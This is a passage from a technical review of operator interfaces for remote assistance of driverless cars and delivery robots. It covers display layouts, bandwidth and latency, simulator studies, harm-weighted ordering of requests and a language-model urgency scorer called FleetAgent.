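7. How long the machine has waited. This tells the operator how far the scene may have changed since the request and how long the machine has been in other people's way. Graf's raters put time limits and other task objectives at the bottom, although people in the later study suggested a countdown. A small figure is enough. A large clock could push operators into answering before they have understood the scene.

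### When extra information gets in the way

One argument for showing the operator everything is that they can ignore what they don't need. Graf tested a fairly full interface with 18 people, using recorded street scenes in which an obstacle or a closed road had stopped the car. Participants pressed a button when they felt they understood enough to take control. In some trials they saw only the recording. In others, the interface added highlighted obstacles, predicted paths of other road users, a laser scan of the surroundings and a map.

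With the full interface, people answered 51% of the questions about the scene correctly, compared with 31% without it. They also took twice as long to press the button, about 35 seconds instead of 17. They reported much the same mental workload either way.

Some of the gain may have come from looking for longer. Graf found that each additional second was associated with an awareness score about half a percentage point higher. At that rate, the 18 extra seconds would account for 9 of the 20 points, although the people who took longer may also have been more careful. Graf estimated that an average operator could need up to 50 seconds to score 60%.

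For a company, this affects handling time, the time an operator spends on one request, including taking in the scene. Adding 18 seconds to each of 100 requests adds half an hour of work. That might be well worth it if it keeps a vehicle from passing a stopped school bus, but it is hardly worth it when the object is a plastic bag.

More information can also make awareness worse. Mutzenich recruited 96 people online to watch driving videos with or without a small rear-view picture, and with or without sound. People understood the scene less well when the rear view was present, although she had expected them to do best with both additions. This suggests that a view irrelevant to the decision can draw attention away from the relevant one. Most of the questions concerned the road ahead or beside the car, so the result does not mean that an operator can reverse safely without a rear camera. Added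 information can also hide a view directly, as when a pop-up message covered the fork camera's picture in Mutzenich's later warehouse trial with remotely driven forklift equipment.

In *Effective remote automated vehicle operation*, a study at the Austrian Institute of Technology, Gafert, Mirnig and colleagues (2023) built and compared two interfaces: a sparse one that met the minimum information requirements from earlier research, and a full one that met the maximum. Sixteen people controlled a real miniature vehicle using a mixed-reality headset, which combines computer graphics with a view of real things. The researchers used the results to derive separate sets of display elements for the two phases of the work, orientation and navigation.

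This division is more useful to a designer than an overall winner would have been, because it means the right amount of information changes during a request. An operator first has to find out where the vehicle is and what has stopped it, and only then needs help moving it. In remote assistance the vehicle drives itself, so most of the operator's job is orientation. Many of the elements that Gafert and colleagues' participants needed for navigation could probably stay hidden until the operator starts to draw a path or takes over the driving.

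Lindgren and Larsson Vahlberg (2023) reached a similar arrangement in *Remote Operation in a Modern Context*, designing an interface for Einride, a Swedish maker of driverless electric lorries. They mention an earlier prototype for public transport with seven screens: three for video, one each for vehicle details, disturbances and a map, and a touchscreen for setting waypoints. Their own layout uses three screens, keeps the video in view and shrinks optional panels, such as cargo details, until the operator opens them. They tried it with a simulated truck view, so it shows what a tidy screen could look like more than how well one works on the road.

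Hiding information is also risky because an operator who does not know that a cyclist is behind the car has no reason to open the rear view. The software can reduce this risk by showing the view relevant to the operator's chosen answer. If the operator chooses to reverse, for example, the rear camera should fill the screen before the software sends the command. The software should also move a fault from a closed panel to the top of the display if the fault caused the request or would make the proposed answer unsafe.

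### A robotaxi behind a double-parked lorry

Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger has stopped behind a lorry in a narrow two-way street. The lorry has not moved for 40 seconds. The car's proposed path around it crosses a solid centre line. The operator has to decide whether the lorry is parked and whether the car may cross the line here.

The first screen should state those two questions above the forward view, with the lorry outlined and the proposed path drawn past it. A short replay should appear beside the forward view. Hazard lights and a driver walking off with a parcel point to a delivery, while brake lights and a row of cars ahead point to a queue. The screen also needs to show the local rule on crossing the line, the people detected nearby, the passenger and the waiting time. It then includes all seven items, but most of the additions take only a few words.

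The lorry also hides part of the road, which the display should shade as unseen. Otherwise the operator could mistake the hidden road for empty road. If the hidden stretch matters, the operator can tell the car to creep forward and scan again.

The interface can offer the side and rear camera views, a map with possible detours and a voice link to the passenger only when the operator asks for them, since they are useful mainly if the car can't pass. It can leave out the battery charge, tyre pressure, mobile carrier and weather forecast unless one of them is relevant to the request.

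It can also leave out the exact speeds of oncoming cars, because the operator decides whether the robotaxi may pass and its automated driving system chooses the moment. Mutzenich's volunteers likewise could answer as soon as they knew what the car should do, and the car would act once it was safe. Lu's participants needed at least 20 seconds to judge relative speeds, so leaving the timing to the car removes one of the slowest parts of the task. The operator should still check that the car's sensors can detect traffic far enough along the oncoming lane for the car to choose that moment well.

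### A robot unsure of a kerb or a slope

A delivery robot has stopped at a kerb. Its sensors measure the height as 9 centimetres, give or take 2, and the robot can climb up to 10. The operator is less able to help here than with the lorry, because video gives a poor sense of depth and a 9-centimetre kerb looks much like an 11-centimetre one. Another camera view of the same edge may add little.

The first screen should show the measured height, its margin of error and the robot's limit next to a close view of the spot where the robot plans to climb. If the robot has already tried and slipped, the operator should see that attempt. The first screen should also show pedestrians, because they may be within arm's length when the robot tips or rolls back.

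The operator can help by recognising what things are. They may see that the dark strip at the foot of the kerb is a heap of wet leaves that has distorted the height measurement, or notice a dropped kerb a few metres to the left. A wide view and a map of the pavement should therefore be one click away. Road speed limits, distant traffic and parcel details can stay off the screen unless the robot is standing in the road.

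When a field robot is at the foot of a slope, the operator needs to see the gradient, the robot's tilt limit and how much its wheels have slipped over the last few metres. The display can show recent rainfall and the route around the slope on request. If the sensors detect nobody nearby, it can include one short line to that effect.

Even with these figures, the operator and the robot may draw the line in different places. Feng and colleagues propose several measures of such disagreement, which they call preliminary. One of them compares the points at which the two stop accepting the terrain:

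*A* = max(0, 1 − |*h* − *r*| / *d*)

For a slope, *h* is the steepest gradient the operator accepts, *r* is the steepest the robot accepts, and *d* is the range of gradients used for the comparison. If the robot accepts slopes up to 18 degrees, the operator accepts slopes up to 12, and the range is 20, then *A* is 1 − 6/20 = 0.7. On a 15-degree slope, the robot would climb but the operator would refuse. If a clearer display of the tilt limit raised the operator's threshold to 16 degrees, *A* would rise to 0.9.

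A higher score means only that the two agree. Both might wrongly accept a slope covered in loose gravel, so a company would also have to check their answers against what happened when robots attempted the climb. Feng and colleagues write that novices often rely on explicit feedback and choose more cautiously, while experienced operators are better at predicting how a robot will behave on the ground. A new operator may therefore need the screen to state the limit explicitly, even when experienced operators no longer look at it.

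Another of their measures is the share of images in which operators correctly read the robot's assessment of the ground. Designers can use it as a simple test of a display element before adding that element to the first screen. If operators misread a coloured terrain map in 20 of 50 test images, they would be better off with a plain camera view and two numbers.

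## Showing the scene through video, maps and marked-up views

An operator can see the same lorry as a camera picture, a shape on a map or a block in a computer-drawn street. The choice affects what the operator can find out and how much data the machine must send over a mobile network that may be slow or failing.

### What each display reveals and hides

| Display | What it reveals | What it hides |
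|---|---|---|
| Live video | Gestures, writing, and objects the software failed to recognise | Depth, anything behind another object, and what happened before the request |
| Recorded clip | How the situation arose | Anything that has changed since |
| Three-dimensional reconstruction | Distances and layout, from any angle | Whatever the machine failed to detect |
| Overhead map | Lane layout, position and other routes | Height, and recent changes such as roadworks |
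| Video with the machine's detections drawn on it | Whether the machine's picture matches the camera's | Details under the markings, and unmarked objects that the eye skips |

Video can show the operator things that the automated driving system has failed to recognise, such as a police officer waving the car through or a handwritten "road closed" sign. A recorded clip can show these too, but if it ended 20 seconds ago, it won't show a child who has since stepped off the pavement.

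People who try remote assistance rely heavily on the front camera. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml had 18 people resolve six recorded traffic situations at a desk with three screens, then rate each kind of information from 1 to 7. All 18 gave the front view a 7. The side mirrors averaged 5.0, the car's speed 2.6, sensor information 2.4 and a satellite map 1.7. The low scores are partly due to the test, in which the sensor panel never showed a fault and another screen already had a simple drawing of the street from above. The map would probably have scored higher if a road had been closed.

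A reconstruction is a computer-drawn model of the surroundings, built from laser, radar and camera data. The operator can turn it to look behind the car or measure the gap beside a lorry. It often contains only a standard block for each object the machine has recognised, which can badly mislead the operator. Suppose a car stops and requests help because its laser scanner has picked up something in the lane that the software cannot identify. If the reconstruction leaves out unidentified objects, the operator sees an empty lane and may tell the car to go.

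Plotting the raw laser points instead would at least show that something is there, but a small cluster of points could be a crouching person or a bush, and the operator still needs the camera picture to tell which. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the displays of Cruise, Motional and Zoox put an abstract drawing of the road and detected objects beside several video streams. This lets the operator compare the two.

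An overhead map can be a stored road map or a live view from above. A stored map is good for choosing a detour, but it shows the road as it was when surveyed, so it may not show the roadworks that stopped the car. A live overhead view keeps distances and angles in true proportion, unlike a driver's-eye camera. *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) lists poor object recognition and the loss of height information among the drawbacks of an overhead view. Cars have no camera high above them, so the live view has to come from roadside cameras or the car's own sensors. A view built from the car's sensors can have the same gaps as a reconstruction.

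### How much data a scene needs

Suppose a car sends live video from six cameras, each using 4 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Together they need 24 Mbit/s. The car could instead describe every detected object with ten numbers: three for position, three for size, and one each for heading, speed, type and confidence. At four bytes per number, an object takes 40 bytes. Sending 100 objects ten times a second needs

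100 × 40 bytes × 8 bits × 10 = 320,000 bits per second, or 0.32 Mbit/s.

The object list uses one seventy-fifth as much data as the video, so it suits a poor network. It is that small because it leaves out anything the software did not identify as an object. Raw laser scans of 100,000 points, at 12 bytes per point and ten scans a second, would need 96 Mbit/s before compression, four times as much as the video. If little in the scene is moving, a single scan of 9.6 megabits may be enough.

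If the connection drops to 3 Mbit/s, the car could squeeze all six cameras into it at 0.5 Mbit/s each, but the operator might get six pictures too blurred to read a sign. It would be better to send the most useful material first:

1. The reason for the request, the car's position and the time. These take a few hundred bytes, and the operator's computer can then open a stored map without using the car's connection.
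2. One sharp still picture of whatever caused the request. A 300-kilobyte picture is 2.4 megabits and arrives in 0.8 seconds.
3. The object list, at 0.32 Mbit/s, so that the operator can compare it with the picture.
4. Live video from the most relevant camera, at 2 Mbit/s.
5. A short clip from before the stop. Ten seconds at 1 Mbit/s make 10 megabits, and with 0.68 Mbit/s to spare the clip takes about 15 seconds to arrive.

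The interface doesn't need to show the other camera views until the operator opens them, and each would then replace the current live view. The still picture comes before the object list because it may show something missing from the list.

There is also a trade-off between image sharpness and frame rate. One clear frame a second is enough for reading a handwritten sign. To judge oncoming traffic, the operator needs smooth movement but can tolerate some blur. If the connection can carry neither sharp images nor smooth video, the operator should not approve a manoeuvre that depends on seeing the traffic.

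### Delay and stale images

Even on a good connection, the operator sees the past. Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between the operator's answer and its arrival at the vehicle. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these one-way figures, in milliseconds (ms):

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 | – |
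| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | – |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 | – |
| Motional, operator to vehicle | 80 | – |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

A dash means the office's report contains no figure. The numbers may not be comparable, because one company may count only the trip through the network while another includes the time to compress and display the video. Motional's two figures presumably differ so much partly because video travels in one direction and short messages in the other.

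The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 km/h, a car covers 4.2 metres in that time. A remote driver who notices the car drifting towards the kerb is reacting to an old position and also sees the effect of each correction late, so it is easy to steer too far and then too far back. At Tesla's remote driving limit of 10 miles per hour, the car travels about 1.3 metres during the same delay, which is still enough to hit a bollard.

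Delay affects advice less because the vehicle steers and brakes using its own fresh sensor data. By Motional's figures, the picture and the answer spend a total of 380 ms in transit. If the operator takes 30 seconds to decide whether a puddle is safe to cross, the network adds about 1% to the wait, and the puddle will still be there when the answer arrives. The office points out that no study or federal standard has set a safe limit on delay for remote assistance. It also argues that every millisecond counts when a vehicle needs guidance in sudden danger. That would be true of a service that relied on operators to prevent crashes, but the companies say theirs do not.

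The argument is stronger when the operator's answer depends on something that moves. If the operator decides when the car should pull out, an oncoming vehicle at 40 km/h will be more than 4 metres closer than it looked by the time a Motional car receives the answer. With May Mobility's worst-case delay in each direction, the difference would be 11 metres. This is another reason to leave the timing to the car.

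Frozen video is more dangerous than a steady quarter-second delay, because the operator can mistake a frozen picture for a live view of a quiet road. The display should show the age of the picture and grey it out when it is, say, more than a second old. The software should also attach the picture's timestamp to the operator's answer, so that the car can reject an answer based on an outdated view. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance from stale images if it "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The car can check guidance against a pedestrian it detects, but not against a traffic light it could not read.

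### A seven-screen workplace

The German Aerospace Center built one of the few complete remote assistance workplaces to undergo a controlled test. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024) describe its seven screens in *Human‑centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*. The three at the top show video, and the row below shows vehicle details, a list of requests and a map. The operator answers on a desk touchscreen that also shows the vehicle's immediate surroundings.

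Forty-one people took part, but because of technical problems only 34 provided usable data. They were 23 to 31 years old and had the kind of engineering qualification that German law requires of a technical supervisor. Each handled three simulated requests. In one, the vehicle had stopped at a puddle that reflected nearby buildings, and the operator only had to give it permission to drive on. In another, the operator set points for a path around a parked vehicle. In the third, the operator chose a new route because a road was closed.

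The researchers added a memory task to imitate the strain of other work. Participants heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the one before or, in a harder version, the one two places back. The table gives the average time in seconds from accepting a request to completing it.

| Request | No memory task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 33.4 | 29.4 | 34.0 |
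| Parked vehicle | 50.8 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| Closed road | 46.3 | 45.3 | 54.1 |

Noticing and accepting the request took another 6 to 8 seconds, and the memory task made no significant difference to that. People took about 7 seconds longer to do the rest of the work with the harder version of the task than with the easier one. They also rated their situation awareness at about 6.0, compared with 7.6 without a memory task, on a scale from −5 to 13. Their rated workload rose from about 6.5 to 10.3 on a scale from 1 to 21.

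People were slightly faster with the easier memory task than with no memory task, though the difference was not statistically significant. Practice is the likely reason, since everyone had first handled the three requests without distraction. If so, the times understate how much the distraction slowed people down. Participants also heard the digits, while the requests were mostly visual, and Schrank and colleagues expect a second visual task to do more harm. They suggest having someone other than the operator talk with passengers.

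Participants rated the workplace's usability at 76 out of 100, but the study tested no other layout, so the rating doesn't show that seven screens are better than three. Wolf and colleagues similarly object that the study was not designed to show which information was necessary, or when. Its performance measures also didn't count wrong answers to the vehicle, so someone who cleared the puddle without looking at it would have recorded a very fast time.

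Handling the puddle took 33 seconds, while Mutzenich's volunteers, using one monitor and four possible answers, needed about 6 seconds to decide which way a stopped car should go. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and the length of the simulated scenes affected the German times, but moving between screens and confirming each step probably accounts for some of the difference. A company choosing a layout should time the screen changes and confirmations separately from the decision.

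### Marked-up video in fog

Fog can hide the scene from an operator even when the video is up to date. Radar and laser scanners may still detect vehicles that the camera cannot show, so researchers at the German Aerospace Center tried drawing those detections on the video.

In an online study that Schrank and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, software laid laser points over real driving footage and coloured them by type of object, such as vehicle or pedestrian. The points improved viewers' measured awareness of the scene when visibility was low. The next version replaced them with three-dimensional boxes, drawn only around the road users that mattered to the manoeuvre to avoid clutter. *Improving road user perception in adverse weather* (Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues, 2025) tested this version with 34 people who helped a simulated vehicle turn left. The boxes reduced collisions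 and improved situation awareness, particularly in fog.

The 2026 experiment repeated the left turn with 37 people and added different camera views. In the scenario, a driverless shuttle had stopped at a busy junction because it could not receive data from the traffic light. Participants watched oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians, waited for a large enough gap and pressed a button to start the turn. Each person did this 24 times, with and without fog and with and without boxes. The fog limited visibility to 25 metres, which a car at 40 km/h covers in just over two seconds.

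Without boxes marking other road users, fog led to more collisions and smaller distances to oncoming vehicles. With the boxes, performance and situation awareness in fog were about as good as in clear weather, and mental workload fell. But people took longer to decide when they had boxes, perhaps because they checked every marked road user first or because the boxes gave them more to process. Since quicker decisions were associated with more collisions, Schrank and colleagues advise against setting time limits for operators.

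The camera's position mattered less than the researchers had expected. They compared a driver's-eye view, a raised view from behind the shuttle and an overhead view, and found no overall difference in collisions, awareness, workload or usability. However, each view covered a different part of the junction. The overhead view showed pedestrians from almost 16 metres behind the shuttle, whereas the driver's-eye view showed them only from about 8 metres ahead of it. The overhead view extended about 70 metres ahead, while the other two reached 116 metres.

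One of the raised views did worse in fog when there were no boxes, but the paper is inconsistent about which. It is the view from behind in the results, but the view from above in the advice to designers. The two appear to be swapped in the table of camera positions. The overhead view seems more likely to have done worse, because its camera was 30 metres up in fog with 25 metres of visibility.

An interface could switch views as the task changes, for example from the front camera to an overhead picture when the operator must judge a narrow gap. Schrank (2026), in *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface*, envisages a workplace that adapts to the situation or to the operator's state. Nick and colleagues caution that moving important information around the screen itself adds to the operator's mental effort. One compromise would be to keep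 the front view in one place and change only the panel beside it.

### A vest that signals danger

Operators rely mostly on sight, so some information could be sent through touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University in England monitored a simulated car surrounded by eight vehicles, or a drone with 14 others around, above and below it. Up to three of the surrounding vehicles or drones then closed in at 15 metres per second.

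In some trials, participants watched camera views on three large monitors. In others, the monitors were off and the vest buzzed on the part of the back that matched the direction of each approaching vehicle. For drones, motors on the chest and abdomen also indicated height. A third set of trials combined the monitors and the vest. After each trial, participants rated their workload and situation awareness. The awareness score is the sum of the ratings for understanding and available attention, minus the ratings for the demands of the situation, and can range from −23 to 67.

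| Average rating | Monitors only | Vest only | Monitors and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

(The paper's text gives 23.7 for the car with monitors and vest, but the separate ratings add up to the 25.5 in its table.)

Awareness ratings were significantly higher with the vest, alone or combined with the monitors, than with the monitors alone. Workload did not differ significantly between the three setups, but a study of 18 people could easily have missed a small difference. Only the combination improved participants' rated understanding of the situation. Wang and colleagues conclude that touch alone is enough for awareness of hazards.

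That conclusion goes too far. People with blank monitors rated their awareness higher than people who could see the vehicles, which suggests that the ratings partly measured how simple the task felt. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which scores on this questionnaire were more closely related to confidence than to accurate knowledge. Participants also reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order. The accuracy of those reports would have been a better test of awareness, but the paper does not give it.

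The test also favoured the vest, because the simulation supplied the position of every approaching vehicle. On a real car, the motors could signal only what the sensors had detected. An operator cannot tell from a vibration whether a lorry is parked or queuing, so the vest would add little for someone answering a request from a stopped robotaxi. It could be more useful in a team that watches moving vehicles, where an operator may be looking at one screen while something approaches a vehicle on another.

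### From the simulator to the road

A simulator lets researchers give everyone the same fog and the same gaps in traffic, and nobody gets hurt when a participant chooses badly. However, Schrank and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have started the turn even when it felt unsafe, because a collision had no consequences. The study's collision rates therefore cannot predict how often a real operator would crash. The comparison between displays is more trustworthy because the same people used all of them.

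Sessions of about two hours also cannot show how well an operator reads the boxes at the end of a long shift, or whether months of practice would make an overhead view as easy to use as a driver's. The workplace, camera-view and vest studies did not vary the network delay or test the effect of wrong detections by the machine. Such errors could reverse the result for marked-up video.

Suppose that in fog, operators wrongly approve 10% of manoeuvres without boxes and 2% when every relevant vehicle has one. Suppose also that they come to rely on the boxes, so that when the sensors miss an oncoming car, they approve the manoeuvre 80% of the time. If *m* is the share of scenes with such a miss, the error rate with boxes is

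0.02 × (1 − *m*) + 0.80 × *m*.

With misses in 5% of scenes, this comes to 5.9%, so the boxes still help, but only about half as much as in a perfect simulation. Above a miss rate of roughly 10%, they do more harm than good. These rates are invented, and the real ones would depend on the sensors and the weather. A company can estimate *m* by having people label recordings from foggy days and comparing the labels with the machine's detections. It should use recordings of actual requests, because vehicles tend to request help in scenes their sensors handle poorly, and *m* may be much higher there than in ordinary driving.

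## Ordering requests and briefing an operator who switches machines

An operator who finishes one request usually moves on to a different machine on a different street and has to build situation awareness from scratch. A company can make these switches easier through the order in which it sends requests and the briefing it gives with each one.

### What each switch costs

In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues timed part of this work. Thirty people each supervised six simulated rescue robots searching an office-like building for victims. When a victim appeared in one of the small camera pictures, the operator selected that robot, found it on the map, worked out which way its camera was pointing and marked the victim's position. The time from selection to marking averaged 15 to 18 seconds, depending on the alarm display. This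 includes the marking itself, but the researchers treat it as a measure of situation awareness because the operator had to get oriented first.

Operators are similarly delayed when they go back to a machine they have left. *Team Task Switching* (2016) calls the time a person needs to return to a task "resumption lag". An operator might tell a car to creep forward for a better view, help a second car, and then have to remember what the first one was creeping towards. The interface in *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at roadworks, has a second display that keeps a chosen car's front camera in view. This may shorten the lag, although the extra picture also takes up attention.

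Operators can also carry false assumptions over from the previous scene. Someone who has just let a taxi use a bus lane in one city may do the same in a city where it is illegal. After seeing five lorries stopped for deliveries, an operator may assume that a sixth is making one too, when it is waiting at a red light. The interface should therefore clear the old scene completely and start the new one by showing the place, the type of machine and the direction it is facing.

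Another option is to make successive requests more alike. *NAVI* (Chen, Korver and Phillips, 2025), a student research poster, proposes testing whether assigning each operator one neighbourhood or one type of problem improves awareness and workload. Lewis and colleagues suggest that handling similar failures in a row saves effort, because the operator can reuse a procedure. But grouping similar requests would probably make the sixth-lorry mistake more likely.

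### Which request goes first

The simplest rule is first come, first served. It needs no estimates and no request waits forever, but a robot's non-urgent request can delay help for a car that is blocking traffic. Serving the most urgent request first solves that problem, but doesn't account for how long each request takes. Serving the shortest request first gives the lowest average wait if all the requests are already waiting and one operator handles them in turn, but this rule leaves out how much harm each wait does.

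A fourth rule combines harm and time. Suppose two requests are next in line. Each second of waiting does harm *h*₁ to the first and *h*₂ to the second, and their handling times are *t*₁ and *t*₂. Taking the first request first makes the other wait *t*₁ seconds longer, which costs *h*₂ × *t*₁. The opposite order costs *h*₁ × *t*₂. The first request should therefore go first when

*h*₁ / *t*₁ > *h*₂ / *t*₂.

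The same comparison works for any two adjacent requests in a longer queue, so the software only has to divide each request's harm per second by its handling time and sort the requests from the highest result to the lowest.

But putting requests in a better order doesn't always help operators. In a second experiment, Lewis and colleagues gave 30 people eight robots that broke down in four ways, some quicker to fix than others. One display listed every failed robot and let the operator choose. The second showed only the robot that had failed first, and the third showed only the one with the quickest repair. The table gives averages for a 15-minute session.

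| Measure | Free choice | Shortest first | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims marked wrongly | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |

Operators fixed somewhat more failures with shortest first than with first come, first served, and made clearly fewer wrong marks. But shortest first did not beat free choice, although in theory it should have unless people were already choosing the shortest repairs themselves. With free choice, operators missed more victims and reported more frustration. Lewis and colleagues suspect that people switch less efficiently when software picks the next robot.

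In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues also considered whether people who chose freely had simply picked nearby robots, which share landmarks. They measured the distance between each selected robot and the previous one. These distances were not significantly shorter with free choice than with software direction in either experiment, so distance does not explain the difference. All the robots were in one building, though, so it remains unclear whether switching between cities is harder than switching between streets.

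These operators were also searching for victims, so they had reasons to prefer one robot over another. An operator in a robotaxi pool has no second task and would lose time reading a list of waiting cars. It seems reasonable to have software choose the next request in a pool and let the operator see why it came first.

### Three requests at once

Suppose three requests reach one free operator at the same time. A car has stopped in a live traffic lane. Another car has parked safely, but its passenger is frightened and may get out. A delivery robot is standing on a wide pavement and cannot determine whether a ramp is clear. The harm scores in this example are invented.

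| Request | Harm per second | Handling time | Harm ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a live lane | 6 | 40 s | 0.15 |
| Car with a worried passenger | 3 | 60 s | 0.05 |
| Delivery robot | 0.2 | 10 s | 0.02 |

Under shortest first, the operator helps the robot, then the car in the lane, then the passenger. The three requests finish after 10, 50 and 110 seconds, an average of 57. The total harm is 0.2 × 10 + 6 × 50 + 3 × 110 = 632.

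Under the harm-weighted rule, the car in the lane goes first and the robot last. The requests finish after 40, 100 and 110 seconds. The average wait rises to 83 seconds, but the harm falls to 6 × 40 + 3 × 100 + 0.2 × 110 = 562. A company that judged its service by average waiting time would pick the order that does more harm.

The time an operator needs to switch machines also affects the order. Suppose that the operator spends 7 seconds of each handling time taking in the scene, so the robot's question needs only 3 seconds after that. If the software left out those 7 seconds, it would score the robot at 0.2/3 = 0.067 and the passenger at 3/53 = 0.057, and put the robot first. The passenger would then wait 10 seconds longer, adding 30 to the total weighted delay, while the robot would wait a minute less, subtracting only 12.

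An urgent request may also arrive while the operator is busy. Suppose the operator has 30 seconds left with the passenger when the car stops in the lane. Finishing first gives a weighted delay of 6 × 30 = 180. Interrupting makes the passenger wait 40 seconds, plus perhaps 8 seconds of resumption lag, for a weighted delay of 3 × 48 = 144. Interrupting is slightly better, but with only 10 seconds left it would be better to finish. If another operator is free to take the new request, neither the passenger nor traffic has to wait.

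The harm from making a machine wait for help rarely grows at a steady rate. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, warn that waiting for an operator could lead to a system failure. For a drone low on fuel, the harm would come all at once. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021) presents a rule that can account for such changes. It scores each robot by how much an operator's help is worth in the robot's current state, then sends the available operators to the robots with the highest scores. The researchers tested it in simulation. Their model treats all operators as identical, so it doesn't account for whether an operator already knows the street.

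### FleetAgent's briefing and urgency score

Ordering requests by urgency and harm requires an estimate of each. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates urgency and writes the operator a briefing. Researchers at Purdue University and Toyota designed it to monitor a whole fleet continuously, so in principle it could flag a car that should have requested help but did not.

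Each car sends a message of about 40 kilobytes. It contains the lane lines, kerbs and crossings as strings of points, the position and predicted path of every detected road user, and the car's own planned path. A component called VecFormer converts each line or path into one unit of input for a language model, then keeps the units most relevant to the planned path. The same scene written as text often takes more than 10,000 units. The language model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, describes the scene, explains the car's intended manoeuvre and evaluates the plan. It also gives an urgency score, where 0 means safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger.

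Peng and colleagues report that the message is 625 times smaller than raw camera images. That ratio is correct, but it is high because the 25 megabytes they use for comparison match six uncompressed pictures of 1,600 by 900 pixels. At 300 kilobytes per compressed picture, the ratio would be about 44. The model took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, compared with 8.6 seconds for a similar model that read the scene as text. At 50 km/h a car travels about 61 metres in 4.4 seconds, so the score can help sort a queue but cannot prevent a crash that is seconds away.

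The training data came from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. To create bad plans, the team sorted human drivers' paths into 15 types and replaced some with paths of a different type, such as accelerating where the driver had kept a steady speed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the descriptions and scores, and people corrected them. This produced 12,754 training cases and 1,982 test cases.

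The table shows two of the test results. An urgency score failed if it was any lower than the human-checked score or more than two points higher. An automatic judge decided whether to accept each explanation.

| Model and input | Failed urgency scores | Accepted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| FleetAgent, compact message | 12.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text | 15.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, camera images | 15.9% | 55.6% |
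| GPT-4o, text | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text | 16.0% | 78.6% |

Gemini had an advantage on explanations because it drafted the reference answers. The other rival models had no comparable training on the task, and Peng and colleagues caution that the comparison was not controlled.

The urgency results look weaker given that 1,693 of the 1,982 test plans were paths human drivers had taken, and only 289 were substitutes. If every human path deserved a 0 and every substitute a higher score, software that always answered 0 would fail in 14.6% of cases, which is close to most of the figures in the table. The true failure rate for such software depends on how the scores were distributed, and the published results don't include it. They also don't separate missed dangers from false alarms.

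No operators have used FleetAgent. The team had no access to a working remote assistance service, so it tested the software on stored data and left trials with people for later. Nobody yet knows whether the briefings help operators switch between cars faster or make better decisions.

A company would also have to add the harm of waiting and an estimate of handling time before the score could be used to order the three requests above. A car standing in a live lane may have a safe plan, which is to stay where it is, and could score about 5 for inefficiency while traffic builds up behind it. The message also has no information about passengers.

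### Explaining why a machine stopped

There is better evidence that an explanation helps people fix a robot's problem. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), 70 non-experts watched a simulated robot fail to carry objects across a kitchen and had to name the cause and suggest a remedy. Some received no explanation, some were told only which action had failed ("Robot could not find the object"), and others were also told why (the object was hidden from view). Other versions of the explanation also included the last step the robot had completed.

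Explanations that gave the reason for a failure helped people identify both the cause and the remedy better than no explanation did. They also helped people identify the cause better than explanations that gave only the failed action. Explanations that gave both the reason and the last completed step were especially useful for internal faults, which people could not see in the pictures. For a robotaxi, "cannot tell whether the lorry ahead is parked" should therefore work better than "path blocked", and an explanation should be more important for a sensor fault than for a fallen tree.

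The best explanation also depends on the problem. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), people and a robot filled a shelf together. Whether people resolved a failure depended on both its type and how much the robot explained. A company could use explanations of a few words for common obstacles and longer ones for unusual faults.

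Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, found a similar benefit with a robot arm that learns from human demonstrations. People gave more informative demonstrations after the robot told them what it was unsure about, such as how far to stay from a laptop, than when they had no guidance or only watched the robot. The explanations in this test were always correct, which a company cannot guarantee on the road.

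The kitchen study did test software-generated explanations, and on average the software produced the right one in about 82% of cases. It had trouble distinguishing an object that was too far away from one that was too close to others, and these two problems need different fixes. In a test with 41 people, explanations from the best version of the software helped about as much as handwritten ones, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. An average gain can also hide harm from wrong explanations.

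### An experiment with a missing alert

A simple alert can help an operator notice a problem even without a written explanation. In a small experiment reported in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while doing sums. They were slower to notice that the robot had stopped when it was following a planned route by itself than when they were steering it directly. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference.

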